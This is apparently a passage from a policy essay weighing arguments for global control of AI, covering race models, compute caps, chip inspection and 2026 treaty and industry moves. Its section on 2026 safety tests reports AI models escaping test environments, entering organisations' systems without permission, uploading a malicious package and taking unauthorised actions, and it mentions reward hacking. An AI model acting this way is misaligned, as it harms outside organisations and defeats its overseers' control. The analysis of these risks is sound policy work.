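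The task is easier in one respect than stopping a terrorist, because most developers do not want a catastrophe and evidence can change their minds. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem for the same reason.

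Evidence will not persuade everybody, though, and the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for the rest, as in the unilateralist's curse. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects in 37 countries working towards human-level AI. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a fatal system safe, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that at least one would do so. If only five had the money and chips to build it, the chance would be about 23 per cent. The high cost of advanced AI therefore reduces the risk for as long as it limits the number of developers.

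### Extinction by default

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, make one of the starkest cases for control in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI companies are on course to build superintelligence, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s.
2. Nobody understands these systems well enough to steer them reliably.
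3. A superintelligence that nobody can steer would probably cause human extinction.
4. Every path that does not lead to a worldwide halt leaves an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

They conclude that governments should build and eventually use an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. The halt would last until researchers could justify resuming, which might take decades.

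Barnett and Scher rate this plan against three other paths. In a national project, the US government races to build superintelligence and take control of AI development worldwide. Under light regulation, companies carry on much as they do now. In the sabotage path, countries slow one another down by threatening to attack rival projects.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
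|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Under these ratings, the choice of policy depends on which danger an advocate has in mind. A US national project would do well against terrorists, because few people would have access to the most capable systems, but Barnett and Scher expect it to make war, loss of control and tyranny more likely. Somebody worried only about misuse might reasonably choose it. Even the halt receives a medium rating for the risk of a lasting bad regime, so it does not solve the problem of lock-in.

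The argument for global control depends mostly on the fourth step, which rests on these ratings, and they are judgements rather than measurements. The low ratings for the halt also depend on governments achieving and maintaining one, and Barnett and Scher list difficulty among its disadvantages. Their more modest proposal, the Off Switch, is easier to defend, because someone who doubts that superintelligence would kill everyone could still want governments to be *able* to stop AI development after a terrible accident. But like Bostrom's surveillance system left mostly switched off, it would give somebody a powerful instrument long before anyone agreed that it was needed.

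### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a shorter argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By destruction the three philosophers mean extinction, near-extinction, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They then ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

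- Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy us.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

Each of these faces a serious difficulty. Large investments and rapid progress make a scientific obstacle seem less likely. A ban needs the whole world to agree, but each country and company would gain from continuing to develop AI. Competition for resources may bring the goals of AI systems into conflict with ours. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful, but the people and equipment it depends on will always be fallible.

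Humanity perishes only if all four fail. If each has an even chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, each would need about a 68 per cent chance of working. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use this reasoning to challenge optimists, who would need to be very confident to rule out a significant risk. The same reasoning shows that someone who finds each of the four doubtful can still expect humanity to survive.

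By the same arithmetic, if each way of surviving has an even chance of working, removing the ban doubles the risk from about 6 to 12.5 per cent. If the other three ways had only a 10 per cent chance each, the risk would be about 73 per cent without a ban and 36 per cent with a ban that had an even chance of working. A ban therefore matters far more to someone who thinks alignment and oversight are nearly hopeless. These figures also assume that the failures are independent. If researchers misunderstood how AI systems form goals, that mistake could cause both alignment and oversight to fail.

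The calculation covers the next few thousand years, so it is a poor guide to urgency. Spread evenly over 3,000 years, a 6 per cent risk is about 0.002 per cent a year. The risk might be concentrated in the years when people first build powerful systems, but that needs a separate argument. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc is more hopeful about the third way of surviving. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself, and add that over thousands of years even nation states pose a serious risk of extinction. Lengthening the period makes the danger premise easier to establish, but it also makes it harder to show that a ban is feasible, since the ban would have to last for thousands of years and no treaty has lasted that long.

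Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that supporters of a ban should take advantage of accidents, which might convince the world that AI is dangerous. They even consider the possibility that preventing small accidents could make a ban less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred object that it may be wrong to let people be seriously harmed for the sake of an uncertain future benefit. The accident would also have to be frightening enough to unite the world but not so bad that the world could not recover, and companies would describe anything smaller as a fault they could fix. The most dangerous systems might cause no accidents until they were too powerful to stop.

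Sterri and Skjelbred prefer to rely on anger about lost jobs. If AI put many people out of work at once, labour movements in different countries might together demand a ban on frontier research. Sterri and Skjelbred accept the uncomfortable implication that supporters of a ban might have to let automation speed up for a while. But this would increase unemployment, which they expect to encourage authoritarians and make it harder for countries to cooperate, so the strategy could easily destroy the conditions for the agreement it aims at.

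### Global governance without superintelligence

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, considers an argument modelled on Hobbes. Without a common authority, countries will compete by ignoring safety and ethical standards, and this may lead to injustice, insecurity and perhaps totalitarianism. A global authority could restrain these countries.

Coeckelbergh does not think the case depends on this. By the time he wrote, the European Union, the United States and China had all introduced or prepared rules for AI, so competition had not prevented regulation everywhere. He argues instead that the effects of AI cross borders, and that people who happen to live outside well-regulated countries deserve protection too. This argument requires neither a world government nor a belief in superintelligence, and councils, international agreements and specialised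 agencies could play a part. He is wary of arguments from superintelligence because they increase the influence of people like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who offer to sell a solution to a problem they create.

This version is much easier to accept than the Hobbesian one, but it justifies much less global control. Some of the problems Coeckelbergh lists, such as security threats and environmental damage, cross borders, but others often stay within one country. If a Brazilian company uses a biased program to choose between Brazilian job applicants, Brazil can forbid it. A duty to protect people abroad is a good reason to agree on standards and help poorer countries apply them, but it is not obviously a reason to impose those standards on a government that refuses. To justify intrusive inspections or force, an advocate would have to show a serious danger to people outside that country.

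### Modelling the race

If countries could trust one another to be careful, much of the case for controlling superintelligence by force would disappear. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gave an early formal account of why they might not. In its model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the winner's level of care. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

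Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by g. If the leader takes care s, the other team can overtake it only by taking less care than s − g. That would be worth nearly s − g to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ g/e.

The leader can therefore choose a level of care equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (g/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 over a complete enemy (e = 1), its level of care is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance is 50 per cent, and at 0.2 or below the leader can take every precaution. The danger is greatest when bitter rivals are close together. In the model, teams may also take more risks when they know more about one another's progress.

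This model assumes that catastrophe is never worse than victory by a complete enemy, which many people would reject. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows catastrophe to be much worse. In its model, two states each choose either to pause or to race, accepting a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they win. If the winner takes everything, victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and catastrophe is a loss of C.

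For two equally capable states, when a racer would have about an 82 per cent chance of beating a rival that paused, the result depends on C as follows:

- Below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each races whatever the other does.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and each pauses if it is confident enough that the other will.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

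C expresses how much worse than defeat a leader considers the loss of human control, compared with how much better than defeat victory would be. No experiment can measure it. A president who thought foreign domination as bad as extinction would set C at 0 and race. When one state is ahead, the two also prefer a joint pause at different values of C. If the stronger state would win 80 per cent of the time when both pause, it prefers a joint pause when C is above about 0.04, but the weaker one does so only when C is above about 3.1. The weaker state may therefore be harder to persuade. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates of C are rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutes for AI safety. Concern has grown, but setting up an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a possible military advantage.

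Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue more directly that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They grant the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about survival. But a system that could defeat a nuclear superpower could also destroy its creators if they lost control of it. Nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Even if the American project succeeded, the few people who ran it could overthrow their own government and end American democracy.

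Under Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to hold back too. They infer that inspections need not be perfect. But the 11 per cent figure depends on the payoffs they chose, and they assume that governments want security rather than dominance. A government that valued ruling the world for its own sake might still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

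Both governments also have to recognise the danger. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If American officials thought that racing carried a 15 per cent risk and Chinese officials thought it carried almost none, the Americans might be willing to pause while the Chinese saw only an opportunity. Until both sides agreed about the risk, evidence of it could do more for cooperation than an enforcer.

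It is not clear that China and the United States are both racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could provoke a real one, in which the United States might be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of its own systems. Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a country can hide a military programme, but it does count against treating the race as unavoidable.

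Talk of a race also weakens regulation at home. A government can normally make its own companies follow safety rules, so competition between two firms in California does not by itself require global control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and officials argue that such rules would let a foreign rival win. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, partly on this ground, but it never became law. Abiri replies that no lead lasts long enough to justify deregulation, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A small lead is indeed a poor reward for giving up safety, but it also means that a country that slowed down alone could soon fall behind.

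### What happened in the tests of 2026

For years the evidence that people might lose control of AI consisted mostly of theory, laboratory demonstrations and expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Such surveys measure experts' concern but don't establish whether it is justified.

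In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during safety tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed this case, and a wider search of 481 million found no others.

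Anthropic examined the models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The models had not rebelled against the people who gave them the tasks, but models that act this recklessly should not be given more access.

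These incidents are good evidence that a capable system can do harm that nobody asked for, and that the people overseeing it may not notice. They are much weaker evidence that a system will seek power or resist control, because testers had asked the models to hack and had removed the safeguards against hacking that ordinary users encounter. But not every case resulted from a mistaken internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

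The damage was also tiny compared with the deaths or economic collapse in Bostrom's definition of devastation. And the incidents are little evidence that AI cannot be regulated, since properly isolating the test systems would have prevented at least the four that Anthropic assessed. Much of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which has signed an agreement giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

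Rendall and colleagues attribute rule-breaking by AI models partly to training, which uses rewards as a stand-in for what people want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. The recklessness in the hacking tests fits that explanation, but cutting corners to finish a task does not show that a model could take over a country or would try to. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon, because developers have no robust means of steering such systems. The incidents support their point about steering, but not their view that people would lose control by default. If superintelligence arrives in the 2020s or 2030s, as they think it might, governments will have less time to build a control system than they took to agree on rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

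## Could global control of AI be enforced?

Besides the shortage of time, the argument for global control faces a dilemma, because evidence for the unregulability premise tends to be evidence against the feasibility premise. Advocates argue that ordinary regulation of AI will fail because anyone can copy software in seconds, and because its dangerous uses look much like its harmless ones. These features would defeat a world authority too, since an international inspector would find it no easier than a local detective to spot a dangerous file on a laptop. If dangerous AI instead requires rare equipment and enormous buildings, inspectors can find it, but so can the government of the country where the buildings stand, and that government may be able to regulate it without help.

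International control could work where ordinary regulation fails if it removed the reason for the failure. Rivalry is one such reason. The US government could forbid any activity in a Texas data centre, but as long as the US and China each fear falling behind, neither will control the technology alone. Together they could control the training of frontier models, the most advanced at any given time, because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of these chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details.

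This reply works for a superintelligence that only a giant data centre could train, but not for a finished model that a terrorist has downloaded. It also supports much less than a world state, since an agreement among the few governments that make or buy most of the chips, with pressure on everyone else, might be enough.

### From counting chips to punishing cheats

To control AI through compute, governments would count the chips, inspect the data centres that hold them, cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, and punish anyone who exceeded the cap.

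At present, inspectors could probably detect a large training run because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, would take 100,000 of these chips about a month. They would use around 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. Sixteen chips, which would fit in a cupboard, would take almost 500 years to complete the same run.

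Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number at the factory, owners would report where it was, and inspectors would check a random sample. If a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 1 per cent of them, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and inspectors would have to check 3,000 chips to raise it back to 95 per cent.

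Sampling cannot reveal undeclared chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News (2026) in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, more than enough for the month-long training run described above.

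This smuggling is strong evidence against American export controls but weaker evidence against a treaty. The Chinese government had no reason to help the United States enforce rules aimed at China. If China had signed an agreement that bound both countries, its customs officers would have been looking for the smugglers too, unless the government was cheating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests updating the software built into the chips so that they can report their location, and checking that owners have scrapped old chips when they say they have. A country that makes its own chips could leave out the location reporting.

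Inspectors who get into a data centre still have to find out what the chips are doing. Arms control has solved a similar problem. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to argue that AI has no equivalent test. Experts do not yet agree on any method of detecting a harmful system before it does harm.

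That is true, but a cap on computation doesn't need such a method. Inspectors would measure how much training took place and wouldn't have to judge whether the result was dangerous, just as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have spared nuclear inspectors from judging intent. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The operator would later have to account for these records by handing over the data and settings, and inspectors would repeat a random part of the training to check that the result matched. Companies will dislike this because their data and settings are valuable secrets, and armed forces will dislike it more.

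Technical progress could undermine the cap itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would fit under the cap in less than four and a half years.

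Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to inspect people's laptops. The draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Much of that research relies on large experiments, so a halt should slow it, though probably not stop it. Developers can also improve a finished model by having it practise tasks, or get better answers by letting it compute for longer, so a cap on the original training alone would still allow large improvements.

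A cheat could try to hide the chips. Power lines and waste heat would make 100,000 difficult to conceal, but the cheat could use fewer and wait longer. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of discovering a secret site in any month. A site with 100,000 chips would finish the run of 10²⁶ operations in one month and have a 70 per cent chance of escaping discovery. With 25,000 chips, the run would take four months and the chance of escape would fall to 24 per cent. With 8,000, it would take a year and the chance would be about 1 per cent. Keeping the number of undeclared chips low therefore gives inspectors more time to find a secret site. But smaller sites are harder to find. If inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance per month of finding the 8,000-chip site, its chance of escape would be 28 per cent.

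An agreement needs a way to punish countries that inspectors catch cheating. The chip-making countries could stop supplying a small country, and its existing chips would be out of date within several years. Nobody has a comparable penalty for the United States or China. An agreement between those two would have to rely on each knowing that if it cheated, the other would resume its own work, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That threat fails if the cheat is already too far ahead, so the cap would have to be well below the level at which models become dangerous, and nobody knows exactly where that level is.

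### Models that anyone can copy

A finished model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights of a very large model take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Someone who steals them gets a trained model without needing the data centre used to train it.

Many developers, particularly in China, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so often nobody has to steal them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record in November 2026, describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. They found that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing them later would take years. Their warning was about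 American companies, which Congress can order to comply, and foreign users would be harder to reach.

China shows little sign of wanting to stop. In September 2026, its ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, called on other countries to promote open-source models, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

A treaty could not recall the models that people have already downloaded, but it could prevent much more dangerous ones, because training them takes many chips. Controlling chips could also limit how widely people use the models they already have, since running a million copies at once takes a data centre. But one or two servers may be enough to ask a model for help with a weapon. Compute controls are therefore weakest against dangerous individuals, the threat that led Bostrom to consider watching everybody, and strongest against a company or government that is building a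 new model.

### Chips and uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear weapons. Several propose controlling chips as governments control the ingredients of a nuclear bomb. In one of these, Sastry and colleagues support the idea by noting that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. They also accept that the comparison has limits. The table sets out the main points on each side, some from Hatz's review.

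| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Large plants in a few countries | A few extremely advanced factories |
| Detection | Gives off radiation | Nothing distinctive, though a large data centre uses a great deal of power |
| Ordinary uses | Few, mainly power stations and research | Most industries |
| Amount needed | Changes little over time | Falls as training methods improve |
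| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Several years |
| What it produces | Each bomb needs its own material | One trained model can have unlimited copies |

Most of the differences make chips harder to control, but their short life helps. Plutonium from the 1950s could still be used in a bomb, whereas a government that lost access to new chips would gradually lose its ability to compete, even if inspectors never found its old ones.

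Many of the works Hatz reviewed discuss an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Critics object that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that private companies now lead AI research, and that AI changes faster than institutions do. They add that no disaster has produced agreement about the danger of AI, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if the two cases differ, since we also learn something by discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it isn't evidence that global control of AI would work.

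After studying successes and failures in nuclear verification, Mauricio Baker argues that the difficulties with AI might be no worse than those inspectors have already handled, as long as governments focus on chips and develop the methods and institutions in advance. Hatz also reports a less encouraging political lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. A treaty that froze AI development while American companies were ahead could look much the same to China.

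Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would keep advanced AI, follow agreed rules on its use, and share its benefits with other states. This might need less intrusive inspection than a ban, but it would divide countries into two classes, which was India's objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It also would not reduce the risk of the permitted states losing control of their own systems.

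### Treaty, sabotage or exclusion

Plans for controlling AI differ most over what would happen to a country that refused. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves much of this open, since it is mainly a list of about 400 research questions, including which chips governments would have to monitor after a halt. The draft treaty is more specific: a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits and could act even against a state that never signed, first by restricting trade and ultimately by disabling dangerous facilities.

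Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and his co-authors rely instead on threats between rival states. They expect a state to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner dominance or escape its owner's control. The sabotage would range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. They argue that no state would attempt such a project knowing that rivals would sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They would deal with terrorists separately, by tracking chips, guarding the weights of the most advanced models, and having companies detect and block malicious use.

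Other advocates want governments to start by passing national laws. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges them to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he calls for measures including licences, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI.

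| Proposal | What it forbids | Who enforces it | What happens to a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Training above a set size, and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Sanctions and, in the last resort, action against its facilities |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A bid for dominance by one state, and chips or secret weights for terrorists | Rival states and chip suppliers | Sabotage of a state's project, and no chips for terrorists |
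| Aguirre | Unlicensed systems and recursive self-improvement | Every country in its own market | Companies that break the rules lose that market |

Sabotage has the advantage of not requiring a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think their theory already describes relations between the most powerful states. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that each project's security would have to keep terrorists from stealing the models while still letting foreign governments see and sabotage the work. Governments would also have to know what justified an attack. AI improves in many small steps, and each may look too small to justify a war with a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call defining such thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clear solution. They recommend putting data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how a conflict might escalate,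 but rivals who could agree on that might also be able to agree on a cap.

If a great power refuses to join, the draft treaty adds little to what sabotage could already do. Its advantage over sabotage is that everyone would know where the line was and have inspectors' reports before anyone crossed it. Aguirre proposes exclusion from markets, which is much less dangerous and resembles the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol. This could sway a company that needs European customers, but not an army that builds AI for itself.

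### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up their phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in OpenAI's incident that summer a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that:

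1. every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress;
3. democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties, and that the third should go ahead "to the extent this is possible". He also said that pacing did not mean halting model training.

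Within nine hours, the heads of three rival laboratories had endorsed Amodei. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, concluded that the industry's leaders had "vowed to limit themselves", but their statements were weaker than that. Elon Musk said that Amodei was right. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and said separately that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. None of them named a speed or a date. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

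The third step of Amodei's plan is more important than it looks. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise unrestrained Chinese projects would overtake them. He hopes that slowing down could give safety researchers an extra year or two. If the lead is only six months, democracies cannot gain that much time on their own, and the plan depends on an agreement with China.

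Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell its shares, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason for someone else to write it, even though the rule may still be a good one. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

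Governments discussed the matter at the United Nations later that month. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. They asked for mandatory testing of models before release, and for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. This institution could call a meeting about a dangerous training run but could not stop it. Neither the United States nor China signed the call.

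The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with a new structure of global governance. Fu warned against major powers that sought "digital hegemony". Britain said it would seek a single set of global standards when it led the G20 in 2027.

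The American government's alternative came on 29 September, when Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

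By November there had been some progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He now proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace the frontier, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The companies had promised none of the four steps of control through compute. Embedded evaluators could check compliance with a cap on training, but no company had agreed to a cap.

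### How long agreement takes

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are a discouraging precedent. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules for them (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. During five years of talks on AI, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 180 if it kept halving every eight months. A cap that inspectors could have enforced at the start of the talks by visiting large data centres might require them to visit offices and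 homes by the end.

Poor relations between the nuclear powers make enforcement harder. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Inspectors knew how to verify that treaty, so better verification methods would not have been enough to save it.

Governments have sometimes moved much faster after a crisis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had argued about a ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in July negotiators from the three countries finished a test ban treaty in less than two weeks. They did it by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. The treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could largely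 monitor from outside the others' territory. An AI agreement made as quickly might cover only the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and leave smaller sites and published models for later.

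## The case that AI does not require global control

Some critics of global control think that governments cannot recall published AI models and should prepare for their misuse instead, so they would not mind a treaty that left those models for later. Other critics doubt that AI is dangerous enough to need a treaty. The two groups deny different premises of the general argument, so they need different replies.

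The best-known case is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) against long-term efforts to keep dangerous models from terrorists. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a modest system of oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against a global regulator in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). In June 2026 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, likened banning AI to banning jet engines in 1920.

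| Critic | Premise mainly denied | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Danger and necessity | AI spreads slowly enough for people to keep control, and defences work better than restrictions |
| LeCun | Danger | The systems that people fear do not exist yet |
| Toner | Necessity and feasibility, for misuse only | Restriction can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it |
| Ball | Feasibility | Nobody could police AI without watching its use everywhere |
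| Thierer | Feasibility and proportionality | Rivals will not give up AI, and the remedies bring dangers of their own |

### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" means AI will change society through the same slow process as earlier inventions, not that it will be mundane or predictable. Someone invents a method, companies build products with it, and people learn to use the products and reorganise their work around them. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent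 of working hours.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. A program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and regulations meant to prevent them, to keep adoption slow in high-stakes work.

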